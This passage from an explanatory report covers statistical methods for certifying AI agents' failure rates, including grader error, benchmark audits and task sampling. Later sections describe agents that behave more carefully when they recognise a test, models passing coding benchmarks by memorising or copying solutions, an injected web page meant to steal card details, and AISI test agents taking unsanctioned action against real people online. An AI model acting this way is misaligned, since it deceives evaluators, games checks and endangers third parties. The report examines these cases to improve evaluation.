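| Also decisions that the agent should have referred back | 100 | 10% | 11.7% |
| Also harmful side effects | 110 | 11% | 12.8% |

A buyer who requires an upper bound of 3 percent would accept the agent under the first definition and reject it under the others. More testing would not resolve this disagreement. If the vendor ran 10,000 jobs and saw the same failure rates, the upper bound under the first definition would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2 percent, but the failure rate under the widest definition would still be more than five times the rate under the narrowest.

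The largest increase comes from the category people are most likely to dispute. If a second team of reviewers judged half of the 50 unreferred decisions reasonable, the final rate would fall by 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the entire failure rate under the first definition.

The definition can also change which agent looks better. A more cautious competitor might have 30 missing bookings, ten broken limits, ten decisions it should have referred back and no harmful side effects. Its rates under the four definitions would be 3, 4, 5 and 5 percent. A buyer who looked only at missing bookings would choose the other agent, which oversteps its authority five times as often.

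### Passing tests and doing acceptable work

Programming provides some of the clearest evidence of how far a fixed check can differ from professional judgment. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The developers who maintain these projects had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR ran the agent's code against tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions.

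The code passed all the tests in 38 percent of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none ready to add to the project, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to make each of them acceptable.

The sample was tiny, the repair times were rough estimates, and both projects had unusually high standards. In March, METR (2026) published a larger follow-up study using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark with automated tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

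The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore adjusted the models' approval rates by dividing them by 0.68. On average, the adjusted rates were about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests, and the unadjusted rates were about 35 points below. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

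The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

Whether a rejected change counts as a failure also depends on why the maintainers rejected it. They rejected some changes because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others only because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon might accept ugly code that works, but a maintainer who must look after it for ten years has good reason to reject it. The tests covered only part of what the maintainers required, though they may have measured that part correctly.

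### Fixing the definition in advance

A vendor that commits to a definition of failure before testing cannot drop an embarrassing type of failure after seeing the results. A fixed definition also makes results more repeatable, because different testers can apply the same rules, and allows fair comparisons between successive versions of an agent.

*OSWorld 2.0* shows how much of the scoring for open-ended tasks can be specified. Programs check the final state of files and websites for nearly nine-tenths of the total score, and a language model answers yes-or-no questions for the rest. Two people complete every task to test the scoring rules, and the developers then run several agents to find loopholes and acceptable solutions that the rules reject. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route, a rule that checks only the places along the way might accept a driving route.

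Fixed checks can still reject good results. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3 percent of the verdicts wrong. The benchmark had rejected an acceptable result in 10.7 percent of the runs, and the task itself was broken in another 4.7 percent. One agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a website and was still marked as failing. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs from WorkArena, a benchmark that checks particular records and fields in business software. This sample is small, but it suggests that fixed checks suit tasks with definite answers.

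When a task had too many acceptable results to check reliably, *OSWorld 2.0* either tightened the instructions or removed the task. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also makes the benchmark less open-ended than the work people delegate. A certificate based on the remaining tasks would be valid for those tasks but could provide little evidence about an agent's failure rate on requests like "sort out the team's travel".

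Judging runs afterwards avoids this restriction. A reviewer can recognise an excellent itinerary that nobody anticipated, or object when the agent splits a large payment to avoid an approval limit. But these judgments are less repeatable. In METR's study, maintainers approved 68 percent of human changes that had already been accepted, so an agent whose code was equally good would appear to fail 32 percent of the time. No amount of testing could then certify a failure rate of 2 percent. The maintainers considered most of the human changes nearly ready, however, so their disagreements were mainly about finishing touches. Reviewers may also judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly.

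The vendor and buyer can fix part of the definition and leave the rest to judgment. Before the test, they could list the missing bookings, broken limits and side effects that always count as failures. They could also give reviewers a fixed question, such as whether a competent assistant would have made the decision without asking, and agree how to settle disagreements. In the 1,000 runs, the listed failures would account for 6 percentage points of the failure rate and the reviewers' judgments for another 5. Reporting both figures would show the buyer how much of the total depends on opinion.

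The parties will still encounter failures that nobody listed. If the vendor has kept full records, reviewers can apply a new rule to the old runs without rerunning the agent. Adding a failure category after seeing the results can only raise the measured failure rate, so the buyer has little reason to object. A vendor that wants to remove a category, which lowers the rate, should have to test the agent on new jobs.

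## Errors in judging whether the agent failed

Even if the vendor and the buyer agree exactly what counts as a failed trip, whoever applies that definition to every run will sometimes get it wrong. A tired reviewer may overlook a ticket for the wrong day, and a language model may report that the agent didn't book a hotel room when it did. These are mistakes about what happened, unlike the reviewers' disagreements over whether the agent should have asked before spending €6,000.

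The grader is whoever or whatever decides whether a run failed, whether a person, a program or a language model. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable runs that it passes. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the grader correctly flags p × Se of all runs and wrongly flags (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). The total share it flags is therefore

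q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Even an agent that never failed would appear to fail at a rate of 1 − Sp.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose the travel agent fails on 0.1 percent of jobs, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. In 100,000 runs, the grader would on average give these verdicts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
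| Acceptable runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 1.1 percent of runs as failures, eleven times the true rate, and 92 percent of those flags are false. It wrongly flags only a small share of acceptable runs, but there are so many acceptable runs that the false flags far outnumber the real failures.

The same grader would report a failure rate of 9.9 percent for an agent that fails on 10 percent of jobs, because its false alarms and missed failures nearly cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the error depends on the true failure rate. This grader overstates any rate below about 9 percent and understates any rate above it. It could therefore make a very good agent look much worse than it is and a bad one look slightly better.

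### Correcting the reported rate

A tester who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. In the example, the correction gives 0.00089 ÷ 0.89, or 0.1 percent, which is the true rate.

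However, a small error in the assumed specificity changes the calculated failure rate a lot. If the grader's specificity is really 98.9 percent, it flags about 1.19 percent of runs. A tester who assumes 99 percent calculates a failure rate of 0.21 percent, more than twice the true one. If the specificity is really 99.1 percent, the same calculation gives a slightly negative failure rate.

To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point at 95 percent confidence, people would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 38,000 acceptable runs. At half an hour each, that is more than ten person-years of work. A zero-failure test for the 0.1 percent limit needs only 2,995 runs, so correcting the automatic grader would take far more work than grading the whole test by hand.

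The correction works better when failures are common. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, using 1,000 test cases and 200 others that people had also labelled. Confidence intervals based on the uncorrected verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the grader's errors cancelled out. Corrected intervals, which also allowed for uncertainty about the grader, contained it about 95 percent of the time, but such intervals can be wide. In one of the researchers' examples, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points required about 200 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the grader.

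A weak grader increases the uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small. For example, if a grader flags 60 percent of failures and 50 percent of acceptable runs, the formula divides by 0.1, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by ten.

### Rechecking the flagged runs

It takes less work for people to recheck only the runs the grader flags. In the example, reviewers would examine 1,089 runs instead of 100,000 and, if they made no mistakes, would remove all 999 false alarms. They would not find the ten failures the grader missed, because those runs were never flagged.

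The rate of confirmed failures therefore estimates p × Se rather than p. To bound the true failure rate from above, the tester divides the upper limit on the confirmed rate by a lower limit on the sensitivity. If 2,995 runs produce no confirmed failures, the confirmed rate is below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the grader's sensitivity could be as low as 80 percent, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.125 percent.

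The tester has to estimate the grader's sensitivity by giving it runs known to be failures. Either limit could be wrong, so a tester who wants 95 percent confidence overall can calculate each at 97.5 percent. The table assumes the grader catches 90 percent of the known failures.

| Known failures | Caught by the grader | Lower limit on sensitivity | Runs needed for a limit of 0.1%, with no confirmed failures |
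|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% | About 5,400 |
| 50 | 45 | 78% | About 4,720 |
| 100 | 90 | 82% | About 4,480 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% | About 4,340 |

Fifty to a hundred known failures are probably enough, since more would save only a few runs. With a hundred, reviewers would recheck about 45 false alarms in the 4,480 runs in less than three days, while grading 2,995 runs by hand would take 1,500 hours.

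A hundred failures are hard to find. If the agent fails once in 1,000 jobs, people would have to review about 100,000 runs to find that many. They could not review only the flagged runs, because those leave out the failures the grader misses. Checking a sample of the passed runs would not help much either. In the example, only about one passed run in 10,000 is a missed failure, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. That result would show only that the failure rate among passed runs is below about 0.3 percent, which is three times the limit for the whole test.

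The vendor will therefore probably have to create failures by changing dates or deleting hotel rooms in good runs, or collect failures from older agents. A calibration set, the runs used to measure the grader's accuracy, can contain far more failures than ordinary use does. Lee and colleagues show that the correction is still unbiased if the grader's accuracy on failures is the same in the calibration set as in the test, and its accuracy on acceptable runs is also the same in both.

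Planted failures may well break that condition. A missing hotel booking is easier to notice than a booking on the wrong side of the city. If the agent and the grader use the same language model, both may misread 3/4 as 4 March, so the grader would miss the failures this agent tends to make. The vendor should include failures that real customers reported, and measure the grader again when the agent's model changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* similarly argues that testers can reuse one calibration for several models only if the grader behaves the same way on all of them.

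### A certification test with an imperfect grader

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a certification test that accounts for the grader's mistakes without rechecking the outputs it flags. People and the grader both judge a small random sample of the system's outputs, which gives estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The grader alone then judges a much larger sample.

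The tester first converts the limit on the true failure rate, L, into the share of runs the grader would flag if the system failed at exactly that rate:

L′ = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·L

The system passes only if the grader flags fewer runs than this by a safety margin. At the usual 5 percent risk of passing a bad system, the threshold is

L′ − 1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′) ÷ N + L²·Se(1 − Se) ÷ a + (1 − L)²·Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ b]

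Here N is the number of runs in the large sample, and a and b are the numbers of failures and acceptable runs in the small one. The terms under the square root account for random variation in the large sample and for uncertainty about the sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose the travel agent's limit is 10 percent, and people grade 200 runs and find ten failures. The grader flags nine of the ten failures and two of the 190 acceptable runs. If it then judges 10,000 more runs, the converted limit is 9.9 percent and the threshold is about 8.0 percent. An agent with a true failure rate of 5 percent would be flagged on about 5.5 percent of runs, so it should pass easily.

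Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of passing a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit is at most 5 percent plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem does not give the size of the extra term. The exact binomial bound has no extra term, though it assumes perfect grading. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny, and they suggest exact bounds as future work. They also advise testers to choose the grader using separate data, because picking the grader that looks best on the calibration set could make bad systems more likely to pass.

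Their simulations used a failure limit of 25 percent, 100 human verdicts and 10,000 grader verdicts. Over 1,000 trials at each setting, the test kept the risk of passing a bad system at about 5 percent or less. With an accurate grader, it also rejected fewer good systems than a test using only the 100 human verdicts. That advantage disappeared when the grader caught 95 percent of failures but wrongly flagged half of the acceptable outputs as failures.

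They found similar patterns with real data, where language models graded two small toxic-comment classifiers and the safety of a chat model's answers. None of these experiments involved an agent carrying out a long task.

A related method, prediction-powered inference, usually rejected fewer good systems than Feng and colleagues' test. It starts with the failure rate that people found in the small sample, then adds the share the grader flagged in the large sample minus the share it flagged in the small one. Feng and colleagues accept weaker performance because their test shows the tester what kinds of mistakes the grader makes. Prediction-powered inference also needs the small sample to resemble the large one more closely. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the two have different failure rates, so a tester could not use it with a small sample full of planted failures.

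In one trial, a small calibration set led the tester to pass a classifier that should have failed. The classifier mislabelled 41 percent of tweets, and the limit was 30 percent. In the calibration set of 25 tweets, the grader wrongly flagged nine of the 17 correct labels, so the tester expected many false alarms and set the threshold too high. A test using only the 25 human verdicts would have failed the classifier. In another trial, the human-only test was wrong and the test that combined human and grader verdicts was right.

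Feng and colleagues also derive when the grader's verdicts are worth using. With large samples, their test is more likely than the human-only one to pass a good system if

(Se + Sp − 1)² > [L²·Se(1 − Se) ÷ p + (1 − L)²·Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [p(1 − p)]

The right side divided by the left is roughly the number of human verdicts their test needs for each verdict a human-only test needs. The table gives this ratio for a grader that has 90 percent sensitivity, 99 percent specificity and unlimited runs to judge.

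| Failure limit | Agent's true rate | Human verdicts needed, compared with a human-only test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.7 times as many |
| 2% | 1% | 1.7 times as many |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 25 times as many |

The approximation is poor for very rare failures, so the last figure is only a rough guide, but the trend is clear. At a limit of 0.1 percent, the grader would need a specificity of about 99.98 percent to be worth using this way. Rechecking the flagged runs is much more promising for an office agent with a strict limit.

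### Accuracy of language-model graders

Lee and colleagues measured seven language-model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to give a more precise result than the same number of human verdicts used alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A grader's accuracy on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Checking a trip also differs from comparing two answers because it requires examining calendars, payments and emails.

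Asking a grader the same question several times and taking the majority answer could help. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) proves that majority voting makes errors fall exponentially with the number of votes, as long as the errors are independent and each vote is better than chance. With three independent votes, the grader in the example would catch 97 percent of failures and wrongly flag only about 3 in 10,000 acceptable runs. That would be accurate enough for Feng and colleagues' test at a limit of 0.1 percent.

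But Rautenberg and Schippkus tested voting with artificial graders whose errors were independent by design. If a real language model misreads an ambiguous date, it will probably misread it again on the next vote. So the vendor would have to measure the accuracy of the majority verdict rather than calculate it from the accuracy of a single vote.

Studies of agent benchmarks have measured parts of the problem. Dong and colleagues re-examined only runs that the benchmarks had marked as failures. This estimates the share of those runs that were marked wrongly, which is not enough to calculate sensitivity or specificity. METR's maintainers examined code that had passed automated tests, but rejected some of it because they applied a stricter standard than the tests did.

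### The SWE-bench audits

Automated tests give the same verdict on the same code every time, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often such verdicts can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects, and an agent counts as solving one only if its code passes every test. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing those with obvious defects.

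For the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details specific to one solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others. Another 5.1 percent had other defects.

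The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, and defective tests are one reason for such trouble, so the figure does not represent the whole benchmark. The defective problems the audit found make up about 16 percent of all 500. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 in this way.

Models could also pass the benchmark's tests through memorization. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one case, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required. A model that has memorized such details can pass a test that rejects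 an equally good solution from a model that hasn't, so the grader's specificity depends on which agent it is grading.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later that year after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under the supervision of researchers, who judged 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both would have missed any defects there.

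The engineers agreed with 74 percent of the kinds of defect that the AI-assisted review had identified. This figure measures agreement about faulty tasks, not about whether an agent had failed. The two reviews were not completely independent, because the engineers could consult the AI analysis after forming an initial opinion. The reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main defect in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the AI-assisted review.

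The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3 percent means about 587 passes. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken tasks, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken ones. Some could have been good solutions that happened to satisfy a badly written test, while others may have been incomplete or copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

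Repeating such a benchmark would not remove these errors, because a defective test can reject the same correct solution every time. A vendor that used similar tests for a certificate would have to recheck the failures and repair the tests that rejected correct work. It would also need people to check the passes for bad work, which might include the agent's most embarrassing mistakes.

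## Which tasks the failure rate describes

Even with perfect grading, a test measures the failure rate only on the kinds of job it contains, and the buyer's jobs may be harder. Reliability engineers address this with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the tasks and conditions a system meets in use. The travel agent's profile would give the share of requests that are for a simple return trip, the share that are vague messages about a whole team's travel, and how often the chosen hotel is full.

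Every statistical bound assumes that the test jobs are drawn at random from the distribution of jobs the agent will get in real operation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore requires testers to generate each test case with the same probability that it has in real operation. If a vendor picks jobs that are easy to set up, the test measures the failure rate on those jobs, and a longer test only makes that figure more precise. Testing on deliberately difficult jobs is good for finding faults, but it does not estimate how often the agent will fail in ordinary use.

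### Two customers, two failure rates

Suppose the vendor sells the same travel agent to a consultancy and a university. The table gives the agent's failure rate on each type of job, and the share of each type in the vendor's test and in each customer's work.

| Type of job | Failure rate | Vendor's test | Consultancy | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple return trip | 0.5% | 60% | 80% | 30% |
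| Trip to several cities | 3% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Group trip with clashing calendars | 6% | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1.95% | 1.15% | 3.45% |

If the limit is a 2 percent failure rate, the agent meets it on the vendor's mix of jobs and on the consultancy's, where it has room to spare, but not on the university's.

If the vendor publishes its results by type of job, the university can recalculate the failure rate using its own share of each type. However, only 150 jobs in a test of 1,000 would be group trips, which make up 40 percent of the university's work. If the agent failed on nine of those 150, or 6 percent, the upper limit on the failure rate for group trips would be about 10 percent. The recalculation also corrects only for the types the vendor recorded. If the university's groups are larger than those in the test, the 6 percent is wrong for them.

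Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build such weights into HIP-LLM, a method for estimating the reliability of language models. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains. The overall success rate is

p = Σ Wᵢ Σ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ

where θᵢⱼ is the success rate in subdomain j of domain i, Ωᵢⱼ is that subdomain's share of the domain's tasks, and Wᵢ is the domain's share of all tasks. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when some of them have few test results. Results in coding do not affect the estimate for reading comprehension. The method also accepts a range of prior beliefs and reports the corresponding range of conclusions, whereas conservative Bayesian inference reports only the worst one.

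Their experiments show how much the task weights can matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, answered 91 percent of yes-or-no reading questions correctly, but only 55 percent of multiple-choice questions from a high-school reading test. Its failure rate is about 13 percent if the high-school questions make up a tenth of the work, and about 41 percent if they make up nine-tenths. The same change raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate only from about 11 to 15 percent, so a buyer who is unsure of the mix takes a smaller risk with that model.

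For their main results, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weighted each benchmark by its number of questions. Coding made up 15 percent of "use" only because the coding benchmarks had fewer questions. They call these weights a stand-in that would not suit a real deployment. They treat estimating a profile as a separate problem and expect it to raise new difficulties for language models.

### A profile that changes with trust

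People may well respond to a reliable agent by giving it harder work, whereas a reactor does not produce harder emergencies because its shutdown system worked last time. Suppose that after a year of good trips, only 50 percent of the consultancy managers' requests are for simple return trips, while 30 percent are for trips to several cities and 20 percent are for group trips. The failure rate rises from 1.15 to 2.35 percent, above the limit, although the agent has not changed. If the vendor had released a new version in the meantime, the customer would probably blame it for the increase.

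An agent's failure rate could fall as managers learn which requests cause trouble and either stop making them or word them more carefully. The agent's past performance would then affect which jobs it receives next. One group of users may delegate a fairly stable mix of jobs for a few weeks, but it is hard to justify assuming that the mix in open-ended delegation stays stable for years. Records of earlier work offer limited help, because they leave out the jobs people attempt only once they have an agent.

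The vendor doesn't need to know the exact mix if it tests each type of job separately. An overall failure rate is an average, so it cannot exceed the highest rate among the types. For a 2 percent limit at 95 percent confidence, the vendor would need 149 failure-free runs of each of the three types, or 447 in total. The travel agent would almost certainly fail this test on group trips, so the vendor would have to improve the agent or exclude such trips from the certificate. The certificate also wouldn't cover a new kind of request, such as arranging visas, until the vendor had tested it.

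### Repeating the same tasks

Realistic test jobs take time to write, so testers often run each one several times. Suppose the vendor writes 100 travel jobs and runs each 30 times, for a total of 3,000 runs. If one job contains a confusing date, the agent may fail it repeatedly, and the vendor will learn little from the failures after the first.

The within-task correlation, r, measures how alike the runs of one task are. It is 0 if the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate of the failure rate:

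effective sample size = M × N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × r]

Here M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs of each. With a correlation r of 0.5, the vendor's 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000 ÷ 15.5, or about 194 independent ones. Running each task twice would be equivalent to 133, and no number of repeats could exceed the equivalent of M ÷ r, which is 200. A correlation this high can arise from ordinary behaviour, for example when an agent fails half the time on 4 percent of tasks and never fails on the rest, for an overall failure rate of 2 percent.

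The formula follows from the work of two Microsoft researchers, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They organise tests into scenarios, instances and samples. A scenario is a set of tools and a starting state, such as those of a retail business. An instance is one task within it, and a sample is one attempt at that task. The variance of the measured success rate is

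v ÷ M + q ÷ (M × N)

where v is the variance of the true success probability between tasks, and q is the average variance of the results within a task. More attempts at the same tasks reduce only the second term. The within-task correlation is v ÷ (v + q), and substituting this into the variance gives the effective sample size.

In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, Milletarì and Kundu measured a success rate of 48 percent. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but accounting for the grouping of attempts by task gave 7.3. The 400 attempts therefore estimated the success rate about as precisely as 47 independent attempts would have.

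When failures are very rare, the effective sample size is only a rough guide, and a simpler argument gives a stricter result. Suppose the vendor's 3,000 runs on 100 jobs all succeed. Independent runs would support a limit of 0.1 percent. But if the agent always fails on 3 percent of the jobs in the profile, a random sample of 100 jobs has about a 5 percent chance of containing none of them. However often the vendor repeats those 100 jobs, it cannot claim a limit below about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence without assuming something about the correlation. To support a limit of 0.1 percent, it needs about 3,000 different jobs.

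Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeated attempts can measure an agent's performance on a fixed benchmark to any precision, but leave uncertainty about its performance on other tasks. In their formula, they also assume that the benchmark's tasks are independent random draws from a wider population. If the tasks are unrepresentative, more attempts cannot correct for that.

The framework was applied to a language model, Qwen-3.8-27B, before and after additional training. The benchmark had five business scenarios with about 100 tasks each. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 47.9 to 62.4 percent, while in retail it rose only from 64.0 to 67.9 percent. On 28 of the 104 banking tasks, however, the model did worse after training. Some of these declines were probably chance, since fewer than half of all the changes in that scenario were statistically significant. Still, a bank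 whose work consisted mainly of the tasks that really got worse would see more failures after the training, even though the average success rate improved.

### When one run affects the next

Runs of different tasks can also depend on each other. An agent that saves a wrong address in its notes may use it for the next ten trips. Salako and Zhao mention similar causes of dependence in conventional software, where one failure can corrupt a program's internal state, or difficult inputs can arrive in clusters.

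Salako and Zhao's model has two unknowns, the probability x that a run fails and the probability λ that a run fails if the previous one failed. The runs are independent if λ equals x and positively correlated if λ is larger. They use conservative Bayesian inference to show how much a small doubt about independence matters. In one example, an assessor who has seen 100,000 runs without a failure, and has no doubt about independence, can be 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor had begun with a 0.35 percent belief in positive correlation, that limit would be 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

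The difference comes from the worst case, in which every run has the same result. A system with a failure probability of 0.1 would then have a 90 percent chance of passing all 100,000 tests. A much better system, with independent runs and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, would have only a 37 percent chance. A very long series of successes can therefore reduce the assessor's confidence. An isolated failure would rule out perfect correlation, so a series with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a series with none.

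Under perfect correlation, a mediocre system can succeed on every run, and Salako and Zhao give two ordinary explanations for how this could happen. The test cases may all happen to be easy, or the checker may be missing the failures. More runs of the same kind would not help with either problem, so the vendor would do better to investigate how it chose the test cases and how well the checker works.

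Starting every run with empty notes removes one source of dependence between runs. HIP-LLM assumes this, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explicitly exclude agents whose memory or tools connect one task to the next. They did ask a model 300 questions in one continuous session, and represented the effect of memory by raising its assumed success rate from 91.5 percent to 94 and 94.5 percent. This shows how a different success rate changes the overall estimate, but not how much uncertainty the dependence adds.

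A firm will probably want its travel agent to remember things, so a test with empty notes would differ from real use. The vendor could instead simulate a year of jobs for each of many invented customers and treat each year as one run. Those runs could be independent even if the jobs within them were not. But at one job a week, 149 runs would take about 7,700 jobs, and if none of them had a failure, they would support only a 2 percent upper limit on the chance that a customer has a failure in a year.

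### How tests differ from use

Even a perfect sample of requests can give the wrong failure rate if the agent meets different conditions in the test than in real use. For example, simulated airlines may never change a price between the search and the payment. If prices change this way on 5 percent of real jobs and the agent mishandles a fifth of those, the test misses failures that add one percentage point to the real rate. A tester who knows nothing about how the agent handles price changes has to allow for it failing every time, and so cannot claim an upper limit below 5 percent on the overall failure rate.

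Simulated users cause similar problems. A language model playing a manager can answer every question at once from a list of facts, whereas a real manager may reply the next day or contradict an earlier message. Testers can add late replies, reworded requests and tool faults to a simulation, but they need to know how often these occur in practice.

Hostile inputs are harder to include in a profile, because an attacker chooses them to make the agent fail. A hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions to send the agent's card details to a stranger. The vendor could estimate how many pages contain such text today, but an attacker who found a version that worked would put it on many more. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues separate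 reliability from security for this reason. Reliability can be studied in an environment without attackers, but a security claim has to specify the attacker's goals and abilities. A certificate for the travel agent should likewise exclude deliberate attacks from its failure rate and report separately how the agent performed against named attacks.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, also undermines the sampling assumption, because an identically worded job can have different failure rates in testing and in use. Suppose the travel agent checks its bookings more carefully when it classifies a job as a test, and fails on 0.5 percent of those jobs but 3 percent of the others. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real jobs for tests, it will fail on 0.75 percent of tests and 2.75 percent of real jobs.

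| | Jobs it takes for tests | Jobs it takes for real | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 90% | 10% | 0.75% |
| In use | 10% | 90% | 2.75% |

The agent would easily pass a large test with a 2 percent limit while exceeding that limit in use. More test jobs would only make the 0.75 percent estimate more precise, and copying real requests exactly would help only if it also made the tests harder to recognise. The vendor could check for this gap by grading a random sample of real jobs. A sample of 500 would contain about 14 failures on average, instead of the four expected from the test result.

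An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of an exercise. That possibility complicates tests that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI gave AI agents cybersecurity challenges and later found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, these attempts were unsuccessful and no real-world harm is known to have resulted. Shivam explains in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the agents had internet access so that they could find their own tools. AISI had also switched off safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do without them.

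The observed rate is 10 ÷ 122, or 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent draws from one population, the exact 95 percent confidence interval would be 4.0 to 14.6 percent. But the runs covered seven models, and 17 of the 19 actions AISI recorded came from one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must account for eight or nine of the ten runs. If the runs were split equally, at about 17 per model, Mythos 5 would have acted this way in about half of its runs. The five models with no such actions would have about 87 runs in total, enough to support an upper limit of about 3.4 percent for that group. The 8.2 percent average would then describe neither Mythos 5 nor those five models well.

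The 122 runs also used only two challenges. If AISI divided the runs equally between them, even a within-task correlation of 0.1 would reduce the effective sample size to about 17. The interval of 4.0 to 14.6 percent is therefore much too narrow to apply to cybersecurity challenges in general.

The interval also does not describe ordinary customers, most of whom keep the safeguards on and do not ask these models to break into computer systems. The closest real population is other researchers who give the same models similar challenges, with internet access and without safeguards. The result gives them good reason to isolate their tests more carefully, even though two challenges cannot establish how often the problem would occur.

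The institute was also unsure how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. If it mistook them for part of the exercise, it might behave differently on a job it recognised as real. But an agent that can make this mistake in a test might also make it in ordinary use. To estimate how often the travel agent takes unsanctioned actions, its vendor would have to sample ordinary travel jobs, with the usual safeguards on, and check everything the agent did.

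## Task length, repeated use and consistency

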